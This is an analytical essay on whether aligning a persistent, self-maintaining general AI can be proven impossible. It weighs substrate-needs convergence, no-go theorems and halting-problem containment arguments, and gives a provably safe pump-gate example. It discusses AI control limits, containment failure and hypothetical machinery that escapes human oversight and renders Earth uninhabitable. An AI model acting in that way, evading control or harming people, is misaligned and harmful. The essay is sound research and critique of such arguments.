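# Whether the alignment of a persistent general AI can be shown to be impossible

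## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do most kinds of intellectual work, rather than a single task such as playing chess. AI alignment is research that tries to make such machines act in ways people find acceptable. Nearly everyone in the field assumes the problem can be solved. A few writers think it can't be solved for one kind of AGI. The main ones are the philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who organises research on the limits of AI control.

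Landry and Ellen claim that machinery that learns, and that builds and repairs its own parts without human help, will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable if it persists, whatever goals its builders gave it. They argue that, over time, the parts that last and multiply will be those that make their surroundings more suitable for machines, and that such surroundings kill people and other living things. In their view, control systems can catch some of these effects but never enough to prevent this outcome. They call the process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system runs on. Will Petillo's essay series *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

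The argument assumes that the problems most alignment research tries to solve have been solved. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, lists four things that have to go well on the ordinary view. Engineers must be able to give a machine its goals reliably, and to pick goals that they would accept once the machine acted on them. They must choose goals acceptable to humanity and not just to themselves, and reckless competitors must not displace the safe systems with unsafe ones. Landry adds a fifth requirement, that a system which starts out safe stays safe at scale and over the long term, and argues that the chance of meeting it is zero.

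### What counts as AGI

Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, defines AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery. "Self-sufficient" means it needs nothing further from humans, or from any related life form, to operate, maintain and produce its own parts. "Learning" means it rearranges those parts based on outcomes it tracks across several domains. "Machinery" means connected parts made of hard artificial material. Ellen prefers that word to "machine" because a system that can swap out its parts and copy its code over long distances has no stable boundary between one agent and many.

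Under this definition, a chatbot is not AGI, but a corporation or an economy would be if it automated its entire chain of production, including the upkeep of its equipment, even if no single program in it were especially clever. Ellen put GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, in a "fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI because it already worked across both images and text, but it could not maintain the hardware it ran on. Present AI depends on mines, factories and power plants that people run. Without those people, the hardware would wear out and not be replaced.

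More common definitions of AGI do not require self-sufficiency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and rates systems with all three as the hardest to align or control. Landry's argument would not yet apply to a system that had all three but still drew its power from a grid that human engineers keep running.

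Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* also reproduces Landry's own definition, in which a general AI senses and acts in multiple domains, and nobody can remove the possibility that it modifies itself. It is also undecidable whether its builders alone have fixed its intentions, meaning that no general procedure settles the question. This wording puts much of the conclusion into the definition. If "general" already means that nobody can settle what the system will intend, its uncontrollability nearly follows from the word, and it is fair to ask why anybody would have to build such a system. A reader asked this in response to Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work in which AGI has "self-agency", defined as having no limits on the decisions it makes. Ellen's own definition is better because it describes a physical capacity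 that an observer could check.

### Persistence and minimal safety

"Persistent" covers the first self-sufficient machinery and all later modified versions of it. The period is infinite in theory, but Ellen puts it at "decades to centuries" in practice, while *Fundamental Controllability Limits* gives over a thousand years. Landry estimates that selection among the machinery's parts would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen repeats this estimate and gives reasons why the process would be fast, such as how quickly factories can produce hardware and how much existing code new variants could repurpose, but gives no calculation for the figure.

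The claim is about what happens if the machinery persists. It doesn't cover a machine that people switch off for good after a year, or one that kills everybody in its first month. The second case is a different danger, with different arguments behind it.

"Safe" is a very weak requirement here. Alignment research usually aims for more, namely a machine that shares human values. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a formal version of that aim from Worley. Let h(x) be how highly humanity ranks an outcome x, and a(x) how highly the AI ranks it. The AI is aligned over a set of choices if, for every pair x and y in the set, h(x) ≤ h(y) implies a(x) ≤ a(y). In other words, whenever people like y at least as much as x, so does the AI.

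Minimal safety requires almost none of this, only that the AI's continued existence does not push conditions outside the range in which humans and other present life can survive. An AGI that ignored people completely but left them a breathable atmosphere would pass. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, sets a similarly low bar for a different purpose, counting alignment as solved if there are any survivors.

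A low bar helps an impossibility argument, because if no persistent AGI can keep the Earth survivable, then none can meet a richer standard that includes human survival. In a reply to readers of Yen's summary, Landry maintained that even "does not eventually kill us all" requires more control than any system can have. Showing that a richer standard is impossible to meet does not show the same of the lower one. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". If people survived but were not in charge, the outcome would fail his standard and still be minimally safe, so an argument that humans must lose control does not by itself show that they must die.

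### Alignment and control

Alignment and control can look like rival strategies. According to Petillo, much alignment research assumes that guardrails, off switches and other coercive methods will not hold a superintelligence. Researchers hope instead to build a machine whose goals are compatible with what humans want, so that nobody needs to restrain it. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *The Control Problem* took this position against Ellen, agreeing that containing an AI as it grows more intelligent is likely to go badly. The commenter worked instead on systems that would keep steering the world towards good outcomes after leaving containment.

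Ellen's answer depends on what control means. *The Control Problem* borrows a definition from an earlier survey of impossibility results, under which system A controls system B if A can influence B so that B ends up in the set of states A wants. A does not have to be human. An AGI that means to keep people alive has to control the consequences of what its own parts do, and Ellen breaks that task into five repeating steps: detect, model, simulate, compare, and correct.

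If an automated chip plant leaks solvent into the groundwater, its machinery has to *detect* the solvent with sensors, *model* the aquifer, *simulate* where the solvent will travel, *compare* the result with the limits for safe drinking water, and *correct* the problem by closing a valve in time. It then has to check the sensors again to confirm that this worked.

Even a well-intentioned AGI has to keep checking what its actions have done, because it is a small part of a larger environment that it cannot fully predict, and small disturbances can grow into large changes. Ellen concludes from this that any alignment method must be a control loop, and that any general limit on control therefore also limits alignment.

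This seems right for machinery that acts openly in an unpredictable world, and it answers the commenter's point. But it leaves open what Ellen, who grants that every method of control is incomplete, considers the real question, which is whether more control is possible than is necessary. Human bodies regulate themselves very imperfectly, yet most work for decades. Since minimal safety requires so little, an AGI with quite partial control might still achieve it.

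### Three claims of different strength

Writers on this subject use "impossible" for quite different claims. To distinguish them, let p(t) be the probability that a persistent AGI causes human extinction within t years of its arrival.

The *no-guarantee claim* is that no method can certify, for all cases, that an AGI is and will remain safe. The claim is about what can be proved, so it is consistent with an AGI running for ten thousand years without hurting anyone. Yampolskiy is its best-known defender. *On Controllability of AI* concludes that we can hope for safer AI at most, never "100% Safe AI". *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks a podcast interview with Yampolskiy into numbered premises. It includes an analogy with perpetual motion, in which guaranteeing permanent safety is like writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more.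 Yampolskiy reaches a practical conclusion by adding the value judgement that partial safety does not count when extinction is at stake. A reader who would accept a one-in-a-million risk can agree with the mathematics and still reject that conclusion.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes a similar claim. It argues that complete alignment, or near-total human control, is inconsistent with general intelligence "even in principle", and that bounded alignment is the best anyone can achieve. Complete alignment is a high standard, and the argument does not rule out minimal safety.

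The *uncontainability claim* is that no method can keep the long-run value of p(t) below any acceptable bound. Suppose society would tolerate a p(t) of 0.001, but p(t) for the best possible design rises to 0.3 and levels off. The AGI is then uncontainable, even though people have a 70% chance of surviving. Ellen attributes arguments of this type to three AI safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, and considers uncontainability sufficient reason never to get near building AGI.

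Ellen's own wording is slightly weaker than the claim just stated. Ellen denies that anyone can *establish* a sound statistical guarantee that the risk stays under a chosen percentage, which could be true even of an AGI whose actual risk was tiny. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has worked with Landry and Ellen on a mathematical version, uses weaker wording still. In *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on that project, Sandberg describes the thesis as the absence of any control mechanism that can guarantee aligned behaviour, which, taken literally, is the no-guarantee claim again.

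The claim Landry and Ellen defend in full is the *convergence claim*, that p(t) tends to one whatever goals the AGI began with. In the example above, the curve would pass 0.9 and then 0.99 instead of leveling off at 0.3, and Ellen holds that no other trend is possible. The argument for this claim is called substrate-needs convergence, and Petillo sets it out in nine steps.

Convergence implies uncontainability, and uncontainability implies that no guarantee is available, but the reverse implications do not hold. Even a correct proof that engineers cannot give a guarantee would therefore not establish whether p(t) ends up at one in a million or at one.

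Petillo's 2024 essay differs a little from the others. It reports that at least some researchers consider substrate-needs convergence provably true, but takes no position on whether it is. It argues only that the idea is plausible enough to deserve a proper hearing.

### How the idea developed

The claim began with Yampolskiy's complaint, in the 2020 preprint, that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable (Ellen quotes the remark with the date 2021). Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't in a class of unsolvable problems before they work on it for years.

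Landry went further in a dialogue called "No People as Pets", which argues that self-sufficient machines would have no reason to spare people who have nothing to trade. The argument reached a wider audience through The Jim Rutt Show, where Landry appeared on 14 March 2023 and again on 31 March to discuss AI risk (*Transcript of EP 183*). One reader of Yen's summary thought the dialogue only restated the alignment problem, since an AI that nobody designs to care about people will not care about them. It remained an open question whether an AI designed to care about people would continue to do so.

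In June 2023, Ellen published a post on whether the alignment of a persistent general AI can be shown to be impossible. Ellen credits all of the technical argument to Landry, a mentor, and left out the formal reasoning to keep the post short. In a long comment, one reader praised the post for focusing on machines' lasting physical needs rather than their passing goals, but wrote that it described a plausible scenario and that calling this a logical necessity weakened it.

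The project with Sandberg aimed to make the argument rigorous. According to its description, nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from sound premises. Landry had formalised the reasoning, but in a mixture of computer programs and a private analytical language that other researchers could not easily check, and explaining one model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. The plan was to study simple binary functions as stand-ins for an AGI and its alignment system, varying their complexity and how thoroughly they scramble information. Convergence on extinction was left for later, separate work.

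Petillo's summary followed in March 2024 and became the entry point to the essay series. Horizon Omega scheduled a three-day *Limits to Control Workshop* at the University of Louisville for June 2025, with Yampolskiy, Landry, Sandberg, Ellen and Petillo due to attend. Sandberg's advertised talk on theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?", and the reading list included two forthcoming papers, one on control limits and one on a logical framework for alignment.

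Formal work has continued on the weakest of the three claims. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, argues that only a narrow AI, one that has stopped evolving in a defined sense, can have a safety certificate that stays valid automatically. It explicitly allows for verifying a general AI as one fixed structure at one instant. The result does not show how likely an uncertified AGI is to do harm.

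### Very hard, but possible in principle

Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, rejects the impossibility claim. He writes at the start of *AGI Ruin* that people could probably build an aligned machine if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. He does not call any of the difficulties he lists impossible, even for ordinary human science, given a century and unlimited retries. He fears that humanity will get neither and will have to succeed at the first critical attempt.

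His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same position. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's central thesis, that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. The thesis would not need those conditions if no technique could ever work. According to Adler's review, the book compares the problem to the hardest space missions, which are engineering problems with no room for error.

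In an older passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Yudkowsky gives his reason for caution about the word "impossible". Calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also admits that when he has called something impossible, he has meant that he could see no way to do it.

The optimistic half of this view has no proof either. In January 2025, Ellen's *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* asked researchers to explain the phrase, which Ellen had mostly seen asserted in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The complaint is fair. The textbook metaphor is about building an aligned AGI in the first place, and doesn't address whether the machine would stay aligned after three centuries of repairing and replacing itself. If Landry is right, the textbook would not help, because the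 obstacle is inherent in self-maintaining machinery and no new technique would remove it. Petillo points out that a difficult but solvable problem calls for a hard search for solutions, perhaps with a slowdown to allow more time, while an impossible one calls for stopping altogether.

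## What an impossibility proof has to establish

People call things impossible for different reasons, and the reason determines what could change their minds. A task is *logically* impossible if it contradicts its own terms. Nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler, and better tools won't help, because using them would break the rules of the task. A task is *physically* impossible if it would violate the laws of nature. A rocket that outruns light would violate relativity, which physicists have tested for over a century, though the idea contains no contradiction. A task is *practically* impossible if the laws of nature allow it but nobody has the means, as with a trip to the Moon in 1900.

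Yudkowsky thinks alignment is close to impossible in practice today but physically possible, and that a textbook from the future could explain how to do it. Landry and Ellen make a stronger claim of impossibility. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen proposes that researchers define "control", "general AI" and "stay safe", list the rules that such a physical system must obey, either by definition or because experiments support them, and then work out whether controlling an AGI contradicts its staying safe. Any contradiction would follow logically from the definitions and rules, but it would apply to real machines only if they obeyed those rules. Similarly, the theorem that a compass and unmarked ruler cannot trisect every angle does not apply to a ruler with two marks on it, which can be used to trisect any angle.

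### The form of a no-go theorem

In physics, a no-go theorem is a proof that something can't be done. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes it as a formal argument that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption has to be given up.

The CAP theorem is a simple example from computing. Ellen, who helps to organise the activist group discussed in *why stop ai is barricading openai*, compares the AGI argument with this theorem in the comments on that post. Suppose a company keeps its customer records on two servers, and the link between them fails. A customer changes her address on one server, and a clerk then looks it up on the other. The clerk gets either the old address, so the records are inconsistent, or no answer, so they are unavailable. If links can fail, no system can guarantee both consistency and constant availability.

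The theorem has a premise about the world (links fail), a formal model (servers that exchange messages, with exact definitions of "consistent" and "available"), and a goal (both properties at once). The proof shows that the three contradict each other. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion can reject any of the three. An engineer might claim to have a link that never fails, or object that the model counts a system as unavailable if even one request goes unanswered. Most simply, the company could settle for a weaker goal and accept addresses that are a few minutes out of date.

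Ellen says that computer scientists grumbled about the theorem and then designed systems that fail in the least bad way. Ellen thinks people should respond to the AGI argument the same way, by giving up self-sufficient machines and keeping a planet they can live on. But database designers gave up very little, because if the link fails for five minutes a year, the company can have both properties for the rest of the year.

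Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, sets out a fuller version of this structure for physics. It has a goal G, physical assumptions P, a mathematical structure M that represents them, and a framework F for the derivation, such as a particular theory. It may also have background assumptions B, such as predictions that experiments have confirmed. In a no-go result, what follows from P, M and F contradicts G or B. The contradiction does not show which of these to give up, and physicists who trust different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same theorem.

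Dardashti's main example shows how easily people overlook M. In 1967, the physicists Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that two kinds of symmetry could be combined only if neither affected the other. One kind concerns space and time. For example, an experiment works the same way in Paris as in Rome. The other concerns swaps between types of particle. Coleman and Mandula listed five conditions for their theorem, and work on the problem largely stopped. In the early 1970s, three groups with other aims, whose original papers didn't mention the theorem, combined the symmetries anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. The new theories used a more general structure than the Lie algebra with which Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries, a choice they had not listed as an assumption.

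Dardashti concludes that a new no-go theorem is an excellent guide to what to try next but an unreliable reason to stop a research programme. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) discusses a result in quantum field theory and similarly argues that valid no-go theorems often help people find another way to reach the same goal.

In the AGI argument, the goal is minimal safety for as long as the machinery persists. The premises are that the machinery's parts vary, selection acts on them, control cannot keep up, and machines and living things need different conditions. Ellen's recipe covers the premises, the goal and the contradiction, but it has no separate step for checking the formal model, which was the inadequate part of Coleman and Mandula's result.

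### Perpetual motion

Some impossibility results hold up. Ellen suggests that safe AGI could turn out to be "the perpetual motion machine of our time", so it matters why nobody expects to find a loophole that allows perpetual motion.

Suppose an inventor claims that a wheel will grind corn forever without fuel, wind or water. If the wheel starts with stored energy E and passes energy w to the millstones each hour, it has at most E − wt left after t hours, because energy is conserved. It must therefore stop by hour E/w. This argument covers every design, without anyone having to look at the inventor's drawings, because conservation of energy holds for every physical system. Physicists tested that principle on many systems unrelated to wheels, and Dardashti counts it among the assumptions that belong to well-confirmed theories, unlike those introduced only to derive the result.

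In the AGI argument, the corresponding premise is that an AGI would need more control to preserve its values than any system can have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* calls this a difference in kind rather than degree, but leaves the proof outside its scope. Nobody has tested the premise independently. The wheel's energy can be measured in joules, but there is no agreed unit for comparing the control an AGI would need with the control available to it. The model Sandberg is working on might supply one. For now, the premise is much closer to the point in dispute than to a law of physics.

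The wheel cannot run forever, but if E is large and w is small, it can run for centuries without violating any physical law. Similarly, a proof that no AGI stays safe over infinite time would not establish how long a good design could stay safe.

### Von Neumann's proof

A proof can also be valid without proving what it was meant to prove. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles had further properties, called hidden variables, that determined each result in advance. In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that hidden variables were impossible.

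The crucial premise is about averages. For any two measurable quantities R and S, von Neumann assumed that

average of (R + S) = average of R + average of S,

even if nobody can measure R and S at the same time. Ordinary quantum states have this property. Von Neumann required it of the hypothetical hidden-variable states as well, and this produces a contradiction.

In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let R be the spin along the x axis and S the spin along the y axis. R + S is then √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring R + S gives +√2 or −√2. Once the hidden variables are fixed, each quantity has only one possible result, so its average is that result. The premise therefore requires two numbers, each +1 or −1, to add up to +√2 or −√2. They can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so no hidden-variable state satisfies the premise.

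*On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (Bell, 1966) accepts this derivation but rejects the premise. Measuring R, S and R + S takes three separate experiments, each with a magnet pointing in a different direction. The three results need not add up for a single particle, only on average over many particles, because quantum mechanics predicts only those averages.

Bell also gave a counterexample in which each particle has a hidden number λ between −½ and ½. For every direction of the magnet, λ determines whether the result is +1 or −1, and the share of λ values that give +1 matches the quantum probability. Bell's model fixes every result in advance and still produces the right averages, which von Neumann thought he had ruled out. Bell wrote that von Neumann's formal proof "does not justify his informal conclusion".

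The philosopher Grete Hermann had made essentially the same objection in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. Dardashti quotes two physicists who still called von Neumann's answer "rather decisive" in 1963. Hermann accused von Neumann of circular reasoning, saying he had assumed, without justification, a statement equivalent to his conclusion. Landry's definition of general AI is open to the same complaint.

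Scholars still disagree about what von Neumann meant. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread him and that the proof does establish a result, but only about hidden-variable theories that represent measurable quantities in a particular way. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, side with Hermann and Bell. They point out that one of von Neumann's four assumptions, the one about averages for hidden-variable states, can be dropped without affecting ordinary quantum mechanics. On either reading, the proof does not exclude every hidden-variable theory.

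Ellen cites Bell's own, more famous theorem as a model for the AGI argument. That theorem rules out theories in which distant systems cannot influence each other, which is much less than von Neumann claimed to rule out. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) adds that some no-go theorems of this type lose their force when the question is what people can build. Bell's theorem limits how nature could work, but engineers can still reproduce quantum statistics on an ordinary computer.

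The risk for an impossibility proof about AGI is that it relies on a premise that holds in familiar cases but that nobody has shown to hold in every case the conclusion covers. For example, living things copy themselves with errors, and selection acts on those errors over many generations. Landry and Ellen need to show that every self-sufficient AGI must change in a relevantly similar way, even one designed to prevent such change.

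### All, some and none

The AGI argument is about every possible AGI and every possible way of controlling it. Claims that generalise over two things at once are easy to misread. For example, even if no single key opens every lock, each lock may still have its own key. The claim that some lock has no key is stronger, and the claim that no lock can be opened is much stronger still.

Let S(m, a) mean that method m keeps AGI a minimally safe. Three claims that sound alike are then quite different:

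| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No method works for every AGI | ¬∃m ∀a S(m, a) | One method that works for all of them |
| For some AGI, no method works | ∃a ∀m ¬S(m, a) | A working method for each AGI, possibly a different one each time |
| For every AGI, no method works | ∀a ∀m ¬S(m, a) | One AGI and one method that keeps it safe |

One safe design would refute only the last claim. The other two could still be true, but they would matter less to a careful builder, who needs only one AGI they can keep safe and can decline to build the rest. The builder doesn't need a method that works on every conceivable AGI, including ones designed to defeat it. Somebody reckless might still build an unsafe AGI, which is a good reason for regulation, but that wouldn't make safe AGI impossible.

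The no-guarantee claim and Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs, both have the form of the first row. The uncontainability and convergence claims have the form of the last row. Ellen clearly intends that form too, and asks whether "any version of AGI" could be kept safe "by any method".

Ellen's two best-known comparisons, to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to perpetual motion, have different forms. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some statement that nobody can prove or disprove within the system. Mathematicians still prove new theorems despite this. The equivalent for AI would be that every control method fails on some AGI, which is the first row. The perpetual motion comparison has the form Ellen needs, because the conservation of energy rules out every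 such machine. But that argument depends on a well-tested law, which the AGI argument lacks.

Ellen has since described the comparison with Gödel as a teaching device to give researchers a rough idea of the type of reasoning involved. *The Control Problem* also concedes that flying machines and Moon rockets once seemed impossible. Listing famous impossible problems can't show whether AGI safety is one of them.

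### What counts as a proof

In the comments on the barricading post, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa called the core arguments crankery. Kwa mainly objected to the language. Kwa thought that understanding Landry's work to Landry's satisfaction would require reading Landry's 517-page book *An Immanent Metaphysics*, which uses words like "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in non-standard senses. Kwa scanned a shorter version and could make no sense of it. About 50 pages of articles on Landry's website seemed reasonably coherent to Kwa, but oddly worded and overconfident. Kwa wants anyone with a real result to state it clearly and in standard terms, because pseudoscientists often write something nobody can follow and then say nobody has refuted it.

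Kwa expected Landry's project with Sandberg to produce a respectable paper, but guessed that its theorem would resemble Rice's theorem and be only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong. Kwa made the same criticism of the typical item on Yampolskiy's list of impossibility proofs. A premise is too strong in this sense if it assumes something that need not be true of real AI systems, much as von Neumann assumed too much about hidden-variable states.

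Ellen replied that nobody had claimed a *mathematical* proof. Landry had reasoned in "formal analytical notation", and because of complaints like Kwa's, they now wrote "formal reasoning" instead of "proof". Ellen added that analytical philosophy and software verification also have proofs outside ordinary mathematical notation. Verification is an awkward example, because a computer can check its proofs line by line, while other researchers have struggled to check Landry's.

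Ellen also argued that the reasoning had to be unfamiliar, because otherwise someone in the field would have found it in the past twenty years. When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked for a link to the proof of the premise about control, Ellen didn't provide one. Ellen replied that the argument takes long study, and that people usually don't get through it if they spend less than a fifth of the time Ellen spends explaining it to them.

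This answer isn't good enough, because a confused argument can be as unfamiliar as a deep one and take as long to study. Ellen also told critics that if they can't find a problem with the reasoning, the rational thing is to accept it. Von Neumann's proof shows why this is risky. Many physicists trusted it for decades, even though Hermann found the problem within three years.

Landry and Ellen need to give readers a list of premises in ordinary words, each labelled as a definition, a tested law or a conjecture, and a derivation that an outsider can check without first learning Landry's metaphysics. Petillo's nine steps supply much of the list, but the step about control, on which the rest depends, has no public derivation. Until it does, Landry and Ellen have an interesting argument with an unproven premise, and they shouldn't present it as an impossibility result.

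Critics of the argument have a lighter burden than its proponents. Nobody has to read 517 pages of metaphysics, and strange vocabulary is a fair reason to spend one's time elsewhere. Kwa quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as saying that scientists would probably consider the writing crankery, but neither that opinion nor the vocabulary shows that the conclusion is false. Anyone who wants to reject the conclusion should say which premise is wrong. Kwa did this later in the thread by asking why failures would build up until they killed everyone when people and automated systems in chip factories already notice and correct errors. That question, which Ellen answered in detail, is a much better test of the argument than whether Landry is a crank.

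## Arguments from undecidability: no program can check every AI

Mathematicians have proved many limits on what computers can do. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey later published in a peer-reviewed journal, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty that they think matter for AI. Many of the best known, including most of those about checking whether an AI is safe, derive from theorems that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results of this type rule out "100%-guarantees" of security, which is the no-guarantee claim. Several later papers try to prove stronger claims using the same mathematics.

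### The halting problem

It can be very hard to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains neither proved nor refuted, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. Anyone who knew whether that program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

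Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose one could, and call it H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program X, D runs H to check whether X stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

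Now suppose D is run on its own text. If H outputs that D stops, D loops forever, and if H outputs that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means the answers a program gives to its inputs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines.

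### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to AI in a peer-reviewed journal. Take any program P and run it on a computer with no connection to the outside, so that P itself cannot hurt anyone. Then build a robot with two instructions:

1. Run P.
2. When P finishes, open the floodgates of the dam above the town.

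Suppose a robot is instructed to run a program P and then harm people. It will do harm if P stops, but if P runs forever, it will never reach the second instruction. If we had a perfect harm-checker, a program that could tell for every AI whether it will harm people, we could use it on this robot to find out whether P stops. This would solve the halting problem for every P, which is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

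Alfonseca and colleagues move from robots to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and can do at least one thing that harms people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

The last part of that definition matters because a guard who never lets any machine act prevents all harm. A more useful guard lets a machine act only if somebody has proved it harmless. The theorem implies that this guard will make mistakes, but each mistake leaves a harmless machine switched off. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that practical checkers will have a small but positive error rate, but they don't add that all the errors can be on the cautious side. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier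 version from 2016, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible without mentioning error rates. In the version published five years later, they wrote that *total* containment is impossible.

A guard could also block the robot when it reaches for the floodgates, without predicting whether it ever will. This is easy in the proof, where harm is a single labelled instruction, but a real guard would have to recognise unlabelled harm in time to stop it. Whether anybody can do that is a question about control that the halting problem doesn't settle.

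### Proving things about one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within two months of publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. A superintelligence also doesn't have to run arbitrary programs, because its designers could build it not to.

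Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle about Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine's size is its number of states, which are roughly the rows in its table of rules. The puzzle is to find which machine of a given size leaves the most symbols on the tape, counting only machines that start with a blank tape and eventually stop. No algorithm can solve this for every size, and none can find which of these machines runs longest for every size. In 2021, nobody knew either answer even for five states, and people thought about 40 five-state machines ran forever but couldn't prove it.

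*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled both questions. A five-state machine that stops can leave at most 4,098 symbols on its tape and run for at most 47,176,870 steps. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and a proof-checking program verified all of it. Allen Brady, who had proved the length of the longest run for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove these values for five.

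No universal method exists for deciding whether a machine halts, so the collaborators wrote many specialised programs, each of which recognised some kinds of behaviour. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs of this type, which can answer "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Such programs are possible because they are allowed to answer "unknown". None of the specialised programs could decide thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs.

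This success has limits. One 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict themselves. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. Even for some machines with only six states, deciding whether they stop seems to be a very hard mathematical problem.

CSER's reply claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. This is probably true of programs that people write by hand. But people found the difficult six-state machines by searching through all the possibilities, not by designing them. Engineers also find modern AI systems by a kind of search, so they can't assume that these systems will be easy to prove things about.

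### A controller that is provably safe

A small example shows how a proof can cover a machine's behaviour for as long as it runs. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank. A simple circuit between the AI and the pump, called the gate, reads the tank's level at the start of each minute. If the tank holds 90 litres or less, the pump does whatever the AI asks during that minute. If it holds more, the gate keeps the pump off. The pump can add at most 5 litres a minute, and the tank starts with no more than 95 litres.

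Let x be the level at the start of some minute.

- If x ≤ 90, the level a minute later is at most 90 + 5 = 95.
- If 90 < x ≤ 95, the pump is off, so the level a minute later is at most x, which is at most 95.

Either way, a level of at most 95 leads to another level of at most 95, so the tank never overflows, however long the plant runs. Most of the specialised programs that Blanchard and colleagues used rely on the same idea. They search for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops.

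The proof assumes nothing about the AI, which could be a superintelligence able to run any program. No algorithm can predict in general what commands such an AI will send the pump, but the tank is still safe. So some of a machine's effects may be provable even if it can run any program.

The proof assumes that the sensor is accurate, the pump can't exceed 5 litres a minute and nobody bypasses the gate. It also covers only one tank. To prove minimal safety this way, engineers would need a similar rule for everything that life on Earth depends on, and a gate on every way the machinery could affect it. Nobody has come close to doing this, but the halting problem doesn't show that it's impossible.

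### The 2026 unverifiability paper

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* is the most ambitious attempt to extend these theorems to AGI. It is a June 2026 preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, of Jaume I University in Spain, and has not been peer reviewed. The static half covers checking an AI that doesn't change, and the dynamic half covers checking one that rewrites itself.

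Rice's theorem already covers the static case if an AI can receive infinitely many inputs. Real computers are finite, and in the preprint Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker could go through every state of one finite machine and look for harmful ones. But an AGI that rebuilds itself may later run on hardware that nobody has examined, so Gumbau Mezquita asks for a guarantee that covers every possible finite machine.

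Such a guarantee conflicts with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true of all finite structures. The proof represents a program's complete run as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. A finite grid that ends with the program stopping exists exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could decide whether such a grid exists, at any size, could therefore solve the halting problem.

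Even one finite machine can take too long to check. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions and a perfect move in each, but no computer could go through them all.

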